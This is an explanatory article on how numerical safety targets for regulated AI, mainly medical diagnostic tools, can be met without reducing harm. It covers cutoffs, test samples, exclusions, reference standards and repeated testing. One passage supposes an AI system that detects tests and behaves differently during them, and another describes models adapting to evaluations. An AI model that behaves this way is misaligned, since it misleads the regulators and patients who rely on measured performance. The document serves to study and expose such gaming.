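# Gaming of numerical safety targets in regulated AI systems

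## What is a numerical safety target, and when has it been gamed?

A numerical safety target is a number, meant to limit harm, that an AI system must reach for a regulator to approve it, a buyer to pay for it or an operator to keep using it. A hospital may want a program that finds at least 85% of the cancers in its scans. A financial regulator may want a lender to approve applicants from two ethnic groups at similar rates, and a city may want its police to answer few false alarms. Such targets appeal to outsiders because they can check a number without knowing how the system works. But a system can reach the number while patients, borrowers or residents suffer much the same harm as before, or a different harm that nobody counts. Gaming means reaching the number in a way that reduces harm by less than people would expect from the number, whether or not anyone intended it.

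### Reading the numbers

Most such targets rest on a yes-or-no test. The system processes a scan, a loan application or a sound and either flags it or doesn't. A more trusted method, called the reference standard, then determines whether the system was right, such as a biopsy for a suspicious mole. Every result falls into one of four boxes, which the table shows for an invented screening program covering 10,000 people, of whom 100 have the disease.

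| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 85 (true positives) | 990 (false positives) | 1,075 |
| Not flagged | 15 (false negatives) | 8,910 (true negatives) | 8,925 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags, here 85 out of 100, or 85%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, here 8,910 out of 9,900, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of non-cases that it flags, the other 10%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease, here only 85 out of 1,075, or about 8%. Machine-learning papers usually call sensitivity "recall" and positive predictive value "precision".

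The positive predictive value is only 8%, despite a specificity of 90%, because the disease's prevalence, the share of the whole population that has it, is 1%. When so few people are ill, a 10% error rate among the healthy produces far more false alarms than there are sick people to find. If the same program screened a group of 10,000 in which 1,000 were ill, with the same sensitivity and specificity, it would flag 850 sick people and 900 healthy ones, and the positive predictive value would rise to 49%.

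Plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is even more misleading. The program in the table is right about 90% of the time, but a program that never flagged anyone would be right 99% of the time and find no disease. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) give the example of a skin-cancer app that claims 99.8% accuracy. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a system always answering "no melanoma" could score about as well. They add that accuracy gives a missed cancer and a needless referral the same weight, a judgement about harm that readers can't see in the headline figure.

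People use "threshold" for both the cutoff and the pass mark. Most systems compute a score for each case, say between 0 and 1, and flag every case above a cutoff, which the developer or the user sets. The pass mark is the value that the measured result has to reach, for example a sensitivity of at least 90%. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues call the pass mark an "acceptance threshold", but in describing a common metric they also use "across different thresholds" to mean across different cutoffs.

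The difference matters because changing a pass mark requires a regulator's decision, while the company under test can sometimes change a cutoff by adjusting one setting. Suppose the pass mark is 90% sensitivity, which the program in the table fails to meet. Its developer lowers the cutoff so that fainter signs of disease trigger a flag. The program then finds 92 of the 100 cases, but false alarms double from 990 to 1,980. It passes, even though it is no better at telling the sick from the well.

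### Where such numbers bind

The broadest legal basis for numerical safety targets in AI is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if its use is on a fixed list, which includes law enforcement and education, or if it is part of a product, such as a medical device, that already needs an outside assessment under product-safety law. Article 9(8), quoted here in its current wording from the European Commission's *Article 9* page, requires the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) to test the system before it goes on sale or into service, using "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to its intended purpose. Under Article 9(5), the risk that remains after all precautions must be "judged to be acceptable". Article 15, set out on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires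 "an appropriate level of accuracy", and the provider must declare that level and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use.

None of these provisions contains a number. According to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, "accuracy" in the Act means how well a system does the job it was built for, not the statistic of that name. The provider chooses the metrics and explains the choice in its technical documentation. It also decides how to combine the metrics, which data to test on and where to set the pass mark, and in most cases it assesses its own compliance. European standards bodies are drafting a standard on accuracy, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to prescribe procedure and leave the hard choices to providers.

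They defend the open wording by arguing that uniform pass marks cannot work across so many uses. In their view, a melanoma detector that replaces a dermatologist's yearly check-up should outperform dermatologists, while one that only supplements visits to a family doctor might be acceptable with lower performance. This is a fair argument for flexibility, but the party that sets the pass mark often has the most to gain from a low or convenient one. The main checks on its choice are paperwork and the national authorities that inspect products already on the market.

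These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems on the list of high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The law firm Cobalt places creditworthiness assessment and law enforcement under the earlier date and medical devices under the later one. Systems already on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A new Article 2(13), reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), allows the Commission to limit the duties in Articles 9 to 15 for products whose own safety law protects people at least as well. Evidence of how suppliers behave under a binding numerical target must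 therefore come from regimes already in force.

Medical device regulation in the United States is one such regime. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may judge the trial of a diagnostic program against a performance goal, which is a minimum for measured sensitivity or specificity. Validation can continue after approval. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco) describes FDA guidance on "predetermined change control plans", documents that list in advance how an AI device will change in use and how each change will be validated. Public contracts set similar targets through service levels, performance figures that a supplier agrees to meet. New York City's contract for gunshot detection, for instance, requires the supplier to meet a stated accuracy.

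### Goodhart, Campbell and the four-hour wait

The concern that turning a measure into a target makes it less reliable is much older than AI. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that any statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) recounts how central banks in the early 1970s looked for monetary measures that had moved steadily with inflation and adopted them as targets, and in most cases the relationship then broke down. The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is a later paraphrase by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Goodhart's own formulation is narrower and more useful here because it concerns the relationship between a quantity that is easy to control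 and one that matters, which can fail without anybody cheating.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who wrote about evaluating social programmes, reached a similar conclusion in the same decade. He held that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it was meant to monitor. The last point goes beyond Goodhart's observation, because it means a target can damage the work itself as well as the figures about it. Thomas and Uminsky give an example from American schools, where officials judged teachers by their pupils' test scores and some teachers and principals altered the answers. An honest teacher who then took over such a class could lose her job when its scores fell back to average.

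The closest precedent for safety targets comes from the English health service. In *What's measured is what matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) studied a system of government that they said combined targets with "an element of terror". Between 2001 and 2005, each NHS trust (the local body that runs hospitals or other services) received a public rating of zero to three stars every year. Bevan and Hood (2006) call this practice naming and shaming in *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*. They argued that governing this way assumes that the part being measured can stand for the whole, and that problems of measurement and gaming do not matter.

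Thomas and Uminsky summarise a classification of gaming drawn from the history of Soviet production targets. Ratchet effects arise when managers hold back because they expect next year's target to follow this year's result, as in the saying that "a wise director fulfils the plan 105%, but never 125%". Threshold effects occur when results cluster around the target. Output distortions occur when an organisation meets the target at the expense of something important that nobody measures. All three have plausible counterparts in AI. A supplier that expects a stricter pass mark next year has a reason to hide a good result, a developer may stop improving a system once it passes, and a program tuned for sensitivity may flood a clinic with false alarms.

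English hospitals had to see emergency patients within four hours. To meet this target, some cancelled scheduled operations to free staff for the emergency room, some left patients queuing outside in ambulances, and some put stretchers in hallways and counted them as beds. Official figures showed 90% of patients seen in under four hours, but only 69% of patients in a survey reported being seen that quickly.

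That gap of 21 percentage points suggests gaming, but gaming may not explain all of it. Patients misremember waits, and they may count from when they arrive, while the hospital counts from when they check in. The gap also doesn't show that the target failed. If, for illustration, 60% of patients had been seen within four hours before the target existed, the official figures would show a gain of 30 points and the patients' answers a gain of 9. The improvement would be real but less than a third of the official one, and neither figure would reflect the patients whose operations the hospital cancelled.

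### Cheating, drift and honest trade-offs

Cases that produce a misleading number vary widely in intent. Volkswagen is the standard example of deliberate gaming. Gasser and colleagues recount that its engineers wrote software that detected emissions tests and changed the car's performance during them. The company met the limit in the laboratory but ignored the limit's purpose on the road. An AI developer could do the same by building a system that behaves differently when tested.

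Perhaps more often, a target is gamed without anyone deciding to cheat. Training a machine-learning model means adjusting it until a chosen measure of error is small, so the measure is a target from the start. If the measure differs from what people care about, training will optimize the measure instead. Thomas and Uminsky describe a study of medical records in which researchers looked for the best predictors of a future stroke and found, among others, accidental injury, a benign breast lump and a colonoscopy. None of these makes sense as a cause of stroke. The records showed who had been diagnosed with a stroke, and people who see doctors more often receive more diagnoses of every kind. A model built on such data could score well on its test set and still overlook people who rarely see a doctor.

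Gasser and colleagues go further, arguing that AI models adapt to an evaluation while it is happening, without anyone having to work out how to beat it. Their evidence concerns large language models and includes OpenAI's disclosure that GPT-4's training data accidentally contained several standard benchmarks. The argument applies less well to a diagnostic program whose internal settings stay fixed during its trial. In that case, the adaptation has to come from people who retrain the model, pick a new cutoff or choose another test set after a disappointing result. They may do each of these things in good faith.

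A developer who trades one kind of error for another, reports both and defends the choice is not gaming the target, because nothing is hidden. In the screening example, lowering the cutoff found 7 more sick people and sent 990 more healthy ones for follow-up, about 141 false alarms for each extra case. Many patients would accept that trade if the disease is deadly and the follow-up is a quick, harmless scan, but few would if the follow-up is surgery. One way to decide is to multiply one kind of error by how much worse it is than the other. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that even this assumes a death and a strain on the health service belong on one scale, which some ethicists reject.

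Motive is hard to prove and a poor guide to damage, since a careless choice of test data can mislead a hospital as badly as fraud can. A more practical test is whether the harm fell by as much as the number implies. This test requires a figure from before the target applied and a count of the harm that is independent of the target's own reporting, such as the patient survey for the four-hour wait. Someone must also specify which harm the target was meant to reduce. In the screening example, the lower cutoff reduced missed cases from 15 to 8, exactly as the rise in sensitivity from 85% to 92% implies. That would satisfy a regulator concerned only with missed disease, but one who meant the target to protect everyone screened would also have to count the extra 990 people.

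## How can a system meet an error-rate target without reducing harm?

In the earlier example of a screening program for 10,000 people, the tool finds 85 of the 100 who are ill, misses 15 and raises 990 false alarms. If a regulator asks for a better number, the developer can try to build a better tool, which is slow and may fail. It is quicker to move the cutoff, choose different people for the test, change what counts as a correct answer, or pool and record the results differently. Because the program is invented, it can illustrate how these changes affect the error rate, but not how often developers make them. Trials of real diagnostic tools give some idea of how large the effects can be.

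### Moving the cutoff

The tool mostly gives ill people higher scores than healthy people, but the two groups' scores overlap, so no cutoff separates them cleanly. Statisticians plot sensitivity against the false-positive rate, with one point for each possible cutoff, and call the result a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It starts at the bottom left, where the tool flags nobody, and ends at the top right, where it flags everybody. Every pair of error rates that this tool can reach lies on the curve. Only a better tool can get above it, towards the top left corner, where sensitivity is 100% and there are no false positives.

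The table gives five points on the curve, assuming that the scores of ill and healthy people follow bell-shaped (normal) curves of equal width.

| Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Ill people found | False alarms | False alarms per extra case, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3.6% | 70 | 361 | |
| 85% | 10% | 85 | 990 | 42 |
| 90% | 15% | 90 | 1,485 | 99 |
| 95% | 25% | 95 | 2,475 | 198 |
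| 99% | 50% | 99 | 4,983 | 627 |

Suppose the pass mark is a sensitivity of 95%, and the developer lowers the cutoff until the tool reaches it. The tool now finds 10 more sick people but raises 1,485 more false alarms. Specificity falls from 90% to about 75%, and the share of flagged people who are ill falls from 8% to less than 4%.

A statistic called d-prime shows whether the tool itself has improved. It is the distance between the average scores of the ill and the healthy, measured in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread), and an outsider can work it out from the two error rates:

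d′ = z(sensitivity) + z(specificity)

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve, with mean zero and standard deviation one, that has a share p of the curve's area to its left. Before the change, z(0.85) is 1.036 and z(0.90) is 1.282, which add up to a d-prime of about 2.32. Afterwards, z(0.95) is 1.645 and z(0.75) is 0.674, which give the same total, so the tool separates the sick from the well no better than before. However, if ill people's scores are more spread out than healthy people's, d-prime changes as the cutoff moves, even though the tool is the same. With only 100 cases, chance can also shift d-prime, so a small difference is weak evidence that the tool has changed.

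Whether the people screened are better off depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm. The change finds 10 more cases but raises 1,485 more false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if one missed case is worse than about 149 false alarms. Raising the share of cases found from 85% to 90% adds 99 false alarms per extra case, and raising it from 90% to 95% adds 198. A regulator who thinks a missed case is as bad as 150 false alarms should therefore want the tool to stop at around 90%, even though the full move from 85% to 95% would do slightly more good than harm. The number of false alarms per extra case also depends on prevalence. If 1,000 of the 10,000 people were ill, the same move would find 100 more cases and raise 1,350 more false alarms, fewer than 14 per case. A measure called net benefit includes the relative harm of missed cases and false alarms in the score.

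To meet a false-positive target, the developer moves the cutoff the other way. Raising it enough to bring the false-positive rate down to 5% lowers sensitivity to about 75%. The system then gives 495 fewer false alarms but misses 10 more sick people.

Moving the cutoff in either direction to meet a target for one error rate worsens the other, which outsiders can see only if someone publishes it, and changes the number of people the clinic refers. Setting targets for both rates makes this kind of gaming much harder. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested IDx-DR, a program that examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. Its sensitivity had to exceed 85% and its specificity 82.5%. Meeting both targets at once requires a d-prime, a measure of how well a tool separates people with the disease from those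 without it, of about 1.97, so a much weaker tool could not pass at any cutoff. IDx-DR achieved 87.2% and 90.7%, which corresponds to a d-prime of about 2.46.

The developers also locked the system before the trial began. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021) explain in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* that researchers who choose a cutoff after seeing the results can overstate performance, especially in small studies, because they can pick whichever value suits that sample. Retesting a system until it passes carries much the same danger.

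### Adding people who are easy to classify

A developer facing a 5% limit on false positives can meet it without missing 10 more cases by adding 10,000 healthy people to the test whom the tool is very unlikely to flag, such as young people with no symptoms. If the tool flags none of them, the 990 false alarms are now spread over 19,900 healthy people instead of 9,900. The false-positive rate falls from 10% to just under 5%, and sensitivity stays at 85%. The tool's results for the original 10,000 people are unchanged, so a clinic that tests 10,000 similar people will get 990 false alarms, not the 495 it would expect from the published rate.

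This change to the sample raises d-prime from 2.32 to about 2.68, even though the tool has not improved. A reviewer can detect the change because the raw number of false alarms stays the same, the positive predictive value stays at 8%, and the share of ill people in the sample halves from 1% to 0.5%. A developer can inflate sensitivity in the same way by adding 100 people whose disease is so advanced that the tool finds all of them. The tool then finds 185 cases out of 200, and sensitivity rises from 85% to 92.5%.

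Epidemiologists have studied for decades how this problem arises without any intent to deceive. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain that tests mostly go wrong on people near the borderline between health and disease. A sample with few such people produces few errors. In their hypothetical example, a test for bacterial infection has a sensitivity and a specificity of 97% in a study that compares 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 patients from an orthopaedic clinic. In the general population, the figures are 72% and 92%. If one in ten of a family doctor's patients with a cough or sore throat has a bacterial infection, the first pair of figures implies that a positive result is right 78% of the time, and the second implies 50%.

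Developers of medical AI often start with a study that takes known patients from one place and healthy people from another. Pavlou and colleagues say that such designs tend to compare "the sickest of the sick" with the "healthiest of the healthy". They cite a review of 184 diagnostic studies in which these designs overstated performance threefold compared with studies that recruited everyone from a single population. The positive predictive value doesn't reveal this problem, because it depends on how many ill and healthy people the researchers choose to include. To detect it, an outsider has to check where the participants came from.

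A similar case comes from policing, where some American officers train to judge whether a driver has taken drugs. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* criticises the research that validated their method. One of the studies included only drivers whom other officers had already arrested as impaired and whose impairment was obvious in a quick examination. In a laboratory study, the officers did worse on people who had taken lower doses.

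Still, an easy sample doesn't always produce a better number. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite an analysis of 23 reviews that found a statistically significant link between prevalence and accuracy in only about a third of them. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Medical Imaging–Based Artificial Intelligence for Osteonecrosis* pooled studies of AI tools that detect dying bone in the hip. Specificity was 93% in the eight studies with healthy comparison groups and 96% in the four that used patients with other diseases, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The two sets of studies may differ in other ways, but the result is a reason not to assume that healthy controls always inflate specificity.

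### Leaving out the hard cases

A developer can also remove people who are hard to classify from the test. Many tools give no answer when an image is blurred or a score falls close to the cutoff, and the published error rates may then cover only the people who got an answer. The rule for declining to answer acts as another cutoff. Suppose the tool declines 500 of the 10,000 people, and 10 of those 500 are ill. It would have missed 8 of the 10 and wrongly flagged 240 of the 490 who are healthy. Among the people who remain, it finds 83 of 90 cases, so sensitivity rises from 85% to 92%, and specificity rises from 90% to 92%. A regulator that set minimums for both measures would see both improve.

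The tool's published sensitivity is 92% in both of the following cases, but the effect on patients differs. If nobody follows up the 500, 17 sick people go home undiagnosed instead of 15. If a specialist sees all 500 and finds every case, only 7 go home undiagnosed, and the clinic has to follow up 1,333 people instead of 1,075. Many hospitals would welcome the second arrangement.

The IDx-DR trial shows that a system can pass or fail depending on how the people left out of the analysis are counted. The trial enrolled 900 people, of whom 892 completed all procedures, but its sensitivity of 87.2% was calculated from only 819. The program rejected the photographs of 33 people as too poor to judge, and 10 of them had the disease. If we add those 10 to the raw counts as missed cases, the program found 173 out of 208, or 83%, below the pass mark of 85%. If we instead count them as found, assuming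 that a clinic would refer anyone it couldn't photograph properly, sensitivity is 88%.

Another 40 people had no complete grading from the expert readers who provided the reference standard. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated that if the program had been wrong about all 40, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%. They say this would still have ruled out the inferiority hypothesis they set in advance, though it is also below 85%. They also reported that the program gave an answer for 96.1% of people with a complete reference grading. Readers can use these figures to redo the calculations, which they could not do from the 87.2% alone.

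Far more patients can go ungraded in everyday use. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) tested the program on 875 inpatients at a German diabetes hospital. Staff could not get an image from 10.5% of them, and the program rejected the images of another 26.1%. These patients averaged over 60 years old, while those who got a result averaged 46. The program's grade matched an eye doctor's for 54.2% of the patients it graded, but for only 34.2% of all the patients the doctor had examined.

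Neither figure is comparable with the American trial's sensitivity, because the German team did not dilate pupils or retake rejected photographs, and it looked for an exact match across four grades of severity. When the program disagreed with the doctor, it usually graded the disease as worse than it was. But the study shows that people without a result can make up more than a third of patients and can be quite different from the rest.

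Statisticians disagree about how to count people whose test results are unreadable. The strict approach, known as intention to diagnose, counts an unreadable result as a miss if the person is ill and as a false alarm if not. Ma, Suri and Chu (2014), in *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects*, compared the options on 26 studies of CT scans for narrowed heart arteries. Counting unreadable scans as errors instead of leaving them out lowered sensitivity from 98.0% to 91.7% and specificity from 87.4% to 76.2%.

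Ma and colleagues consider the lower figures too harsh. They argue that leaving out unreadable scans gives the right answer as long as the chance of a scan being unreadable depends only on things the researchers know, such as whether the person is ill, and not on what the scan would have shown. In their simulations, when a tenth of the results were unreadable, the strict approach understated both a true sensitivity of 70% and a true specificity of 90% by about an eighth.

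Ma and colleagues' condition is plausible for some refusals and not for others. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* separates results that nobody can interpret, for example because the image is poor, from intermediate results that fall between clearly positive and clearly negative. A blurred photograph may have little to do with what the tool would have concluded, but intermediate scores belong to the people the tool is most likely to get wrong. Even when Ma and colleagues are right about the accuracy of the scan, a target meant to protect everyone who comes for a test has to include those who leave without an answer. Researchers can report both calculations. *Large Language Models Meet Gynecologic Ultrasound*, which tested ChatGPT on 300 growths in and around the ovaries, counts inconclusive answers as errors in its main analysis and also gives the figures without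 them.

### Loosening the reference standard

So far the reference standard has always been right about who is ill. Suppose instead that it misses 10 of the 15 sick people whom the tool missed, perhaps because their signs of disease are too faint for either to detect. Those 10 people are still ill, but they are recorded as healthy, so their results from the tool count as correct. The records now show 90 cases, of which the tool found 85, so sensitivity rises from 85% to 94%, while specificity barely changes.

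An almost identical version of IDx-DR had earlier reached a sensitivity of 97% in a laboratory study, about 10 percentage points higher than in the trial. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the reference standard. The experts in the laboratory study judged the same flat photographs that the program analysed, while those in the trial had stereo photographs that covered more than twice the area of the retina. The laboratory study also had better images and a less representative group of patients, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the reference standard.

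The trial also used a scan that measures the thickness of the retina, which found swelling at the centre of the retina in 19 people. The experts had spotted only 6 of them from the photographs. When the researchers added the scan to the reference standard, the program's sensitivity fell from 87.2% to 85.9%. The drop is small, but it uses up more than half of the margin above the pass mark.

A poor reference standard can also make a tool look worse than it is. Pavlou and colleagues describe a study of chest CT for Covid-19 that reported a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of only 25%. Its reference was a single laboratory swab test, which can miss early infections. Some of the scan's apparent false alarms may therefore have been real cases, and the true specificity may have been higher. A developer trying to meet a target would drop a reference that hurts its figures and keep one that helps,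 so the reference needs to be chosen before the results are known.

The most dependable way to improve the numbers is to recheck only the disagreements, a practice called discrepant resolution. In the screening program, the tool and the reference standard disagree about 1,005 people, of whom 15 are missed cases and 990 are false alarms. Suppose a second test indicates that 5 of the missed cases were healthy and 100 of the false alarms were real cases. The tool has now found 185 of 195 cases, so its sensitivity is 95%, and its specificity has risen to 91%. A second test that gave random answers would also improve both figures, because it can turn disagreements into agreements but never the reverse. Nobody rechecks the 8,995 people on whom the tool and the reference standard agreed, though both may have been wrong about some of them. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from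 Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* gives special attention to the problems with this practice in its advice on inappropriate methods.

Ordinary medical routine can also distort the results, because doctors rarely order a biopsy for someone whose scan was clear. If only the 1,075 flagged people have the reference test, the study will find 85 cases and no missed ones, so sensitivity will appear to be 100%. This is often nobody's fault, since it may be unethical to perform invasive tests on everyone. To make these problems visible, the study's protocol should state who had the reference test, whether the people interpreting it knew the tool's answer, and how many cases they looked at again. *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* advises researchers to report "positive and negative agreement" instead of sensitivity and specificity when the comparison method is itself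 imperfect.

### Averaging over groups

A single average can hide a group for whom the tool works poorly. Suppose 80 of the 100 ill people belong to a majority group and 20 to a minority. The tool finds 76 of the 80 (95%) and 9 of the 20 (45%), for an overall sensitivity of 85%. If the pass mark rises to 88%, the developer can reach it by finding 3 more cases in the majority, for whom there is probably more training data. The tool would still miss 11 of the 20 ill people in the minority.

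The developer could also raise the tool's score by changing the mix of people in the test. If the minority makes up only a tenth of the cases, the same tool scores 90%. This can happen unintentionally if a hospital that supplies the test data treats few people from that group.

Results for each group would expose the problem, and the AI Act requires providers to document accuracy for the specific people or groups on whom the system is intended to be used. But Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that a developer who balances test data by sex and by ethnicity separately may still have a poor estimate for people who combine two traits, such as black women. They also leave open whether a system should have to pass for every relevant group or only overall.

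Small samples also make it hard to detect poor performance in a subgroup. If a system finds 9 of 20 cases, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 68%. The IDx-DR trial found no significant effect of race or ethnicity on sensitivity, which is reassuring for its larger groups. But only 12 of the 819 people analysed were Asian, and at the trial's overall rate of disease, about 3 of them would have had the disease, too few for the trial to detect a serious weakness in that group.

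### Recording fewer harms

Some targets limit the number of harms rather than the rate. Suppose the screening program sends 15 sick people home undiagnosed in a year, and its target allows no more than 10 recorded missed cases. A missed case counts if it comes to light within 12 months of a clear result, as all 15 do. The operator then shortens the period to six months, and 6 of the 15 come to light too late to count. The program now records 9 missed cases and meets its target, although it still missed 15. The operator could get a similar result by blaming some of the misses on the doctor who signed the report, or by grading them as delays that caused no harm. Staff might also leave some of them unreported.

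Pavlou and colleagues cite a review of studies of MRI scans for early multiple sclerosis, which followed patients for an average of between 7 months and 14 years to see who developed the disease. Studies with shorter follow-up tended to overstate the scans' sensitivity because some patients whom the scan had missed were not yet ill enough to be diagnosed.

An error count can also exclude a harm that falls outside the tool's defined job. In the IDx-DR trial, the program did not flag 6 people who had an enlarged hollow in the optic nerve, a possible sign of glaucoma, and Abràmoff and colleagues estimated that about 2 of them had some form of the disease. These people do not count as missed cases because the program looks only for damage from diabetes. The researchers drew attention to this limit, which is reasonable for a trial, but a patient who takes a clear result to mean healthy eyes could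 still come to harm.

A raw count of missed cases also falls when an operator uses the tool less. If the program screened only 5,000 people, it would miss 7 or 8 cases instead of 15 and easily meet its target. About 50 sick people would not be screened, and the count would include none of them.

Reclassification usually leaves evidence, such as a change of definition shortly before the count fell, or a drop in serious incidents matched by a rise in minor ones. Unreported events don't appear in the operator's files, so to find them an inspector needs a source the operator does not control, such as a disease registry, insurance claims or a survey of patients. Even then, a rise or fall in the count is hard to interpret, because a hospital that starts to report its mistakes more honestly will at first seem to be getting more dangerous.

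## Can a system pass by being tested until it passes?

A system's measured sensitivity depends partly on which patients happen to be in the test. A developer whose system falls just short of the pass mark can test it again, on different patients or after a small change, and submit only the result that passes. Adjusting or retesting a system until it just passes is called threshold-seeking. Each test may be sound, with suitable patients and a strict reference standard, but the submitted result is misleading because the developer doesn't report the failed tests.

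### How failed tests add up to a pass

To allow for chance, a regulator may require a test result so good that a system whose true performance is exactly at the pass mark would achieve it only 5% of the time. If a developer tests such a system on ten separate groups of patients, the chance that it fails every test is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chance that it passes at least once is about 40%. With 20 groups, the chance of at least one pass rises to about 64%.

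The odds of passing are better still if the regulator looks only at the measured figure. The screening program from the earlier sections has a true sensitivity of 85%. If the pass mark is 90% and each test includes 100 people who are ill, the program will find at least 90 of them about 10% of the time, so it has a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten tests. With 1,000 ill people in each test, its chance of scoring at least 90% is less than one in 100,000, so retesting is very unlikely to help. Threshold-seeking works best when the system is close to the pass mark and the test is small.

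A regulator that knows a developer will make ten attempts can correct for the repeated testing by lowering the chance of a false pass on each attempt from 5% to 0.5%, which keeps the overall chance just under 5%. Good systems then need larger trials to pass, and the correction fails if the developer hides some of its attempts.

A developer can also get several attempts out of one group of patients. Suppose it tests ten versions of the program on the same 100 ill people, and each version has a true sensitivity of 85% but misses different people. The best of the ten will typically find about 90, though its sensitivity on new patients will still be 85%. The developer submits that version with its score, and a reader sees a single passed test.

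Versions of the same program usually share most of their mistakes, so ten versions give fewer than ten independent chances to pass. But a developer can easily run the test again, and one who sees which patients a version missed can adjust the next version to catch them. After many rounds, the program may work much better for those 100 people than for anyone else. A lender can search the same way for a credit model that meets a fairness limit.

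The FDA acknowledges this problem in its research on AI devices that change over time. Good medical test data are expensive, so companies want to reuse them, but repeated use can produce overly optimistic results that do not hold for new patients. The agency says regulators still need safe methods of reuse. Computer scientists have developed some for machine-learning competitions, in which entrants submit one model after another for scoring on the same data. However, *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) points out that these methods cannot evaluate an update that relies on patient information nobody had measured before. Keeping the test data hidden from the developer would avoid much of the trouble.

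### Results that heap above round numbers

Threshold-seeking is hard to detect in one published result, but it can leave a pattern across thousands. In *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models*, White, Parsons and colleagues (2023) looked for that pattern in the AUC, the area under the ROC curve. The AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it. A model that guesses at random scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

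Researchers often call an AUC above 0.7 "acceptable", above 0.8 "excellent" and above 0.9 "outstanding", although some use other labels for the same ranges. White and colleagues say these boundaries have no scientific basis, but anyone hoping to publish a model would still rather report 0.81 than 0.79.

White and colleagues searched more than 19 million abstracts from the PubMed database of medical research, downloaded in July 2022, and found 306,888 AUC values in 96,986 of them. About 214,000 were main results, and the rest were the ends of confidence intervals. The team sorted the main results into bins one hundredth wide and drew a smooth curve through the counts. Compared with the curve, there were clear excesses just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and shortfalls just below, amounting to thousands of unexpected results. The team had left out values given to only one decimal place, so rounding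 0.79 up to 0.8 did not create the excess.

The same jumps appeared when the team kept only the highest AUC from each abstract. White and colleagues list many ways to raise a model's AUC, such as dropping patients who are hard to fit, changing the outcome the model predicts, or collecting more data until the result looks good. They add that some researchers who do these things believe they are following standard practice.

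Journals could produce a similar pattern by rejecting models that score 0.79. To check this, White and colleagues looked separately at *PLOS ONE*, which does not select papers for novelty or impact, and found much the same jump above 0.8. This suggests that authors are responsible, but it does not prove that they reanalysed their data. Some may never have submitted their disappointing models.

No regulator refuses a licence to a published model because its AUC is 0.79, so the study shows that results can cluster around cutoffs even when they only define informal labels. It doesn't show how common threshold-seeking is among device makers, who have more money at stake than most academics but whose trials regulators examine more closely.

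### What a bunching test can and cannot show

Economists call this kind of analysis a bunching test. It compares reported results with an estimate of what people would have reported without the threshold. The analyst usually gets that estimate from a smooth curve that is not flexible enough to follow a sudden spike. Suppose a regulator has results from 1,000 trials, and the curve predicts 50 at a sensitivity of 84% and 50 at 85%, the pass mark. If there are actually 20 at 84% and 80 at 85%, about 30 results seem to have moved up to the pass mark.

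The test cannot identify those 30, because they look the same as the 50 that would have been at 85% anyway. It also cannot show how the 30 reached 85%. Some developers may have retested until they passed by luck, and others may have hidden their failures. But some may have noticed that their system fell short and improved it until it passed, which is what the regulator wanted.

The answer also depends on what the curve of AUC values would look like without any manipulation. White and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know this, though they are confident that the curve would be fairly smooth. A regulator that has approved only a dozen comparable devices has too few results to draw a useful curve. Developers may also be selecting results even if there is no spike just above the pass mark, because someone who always runs ten tests and reports the best will often score well above it.

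### IDx-DR: goals fixed in advance

A single trial gives only one result, so a reviewer has to check how the researchers ran it. The trial of IDx-DR, the program that looks for diabetic eye disease, left little room for retesting. The manufacturer, IDx, paid for the study, but an outside company held the locked program, the images and the results, and denied IDx access until the data were final. Nobody analysed the results partway through.

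The formal statistical test that Abràmoff and colleagues used in the trial only had to rule out a true sensitivity below 75% and a true specificity below 77.5%, with a 2.5% risk of a false pass on each. The measured values exceeded 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, which were the figures the researchers expected when they planned the size of the trial and which also reflected regulatory requirements.

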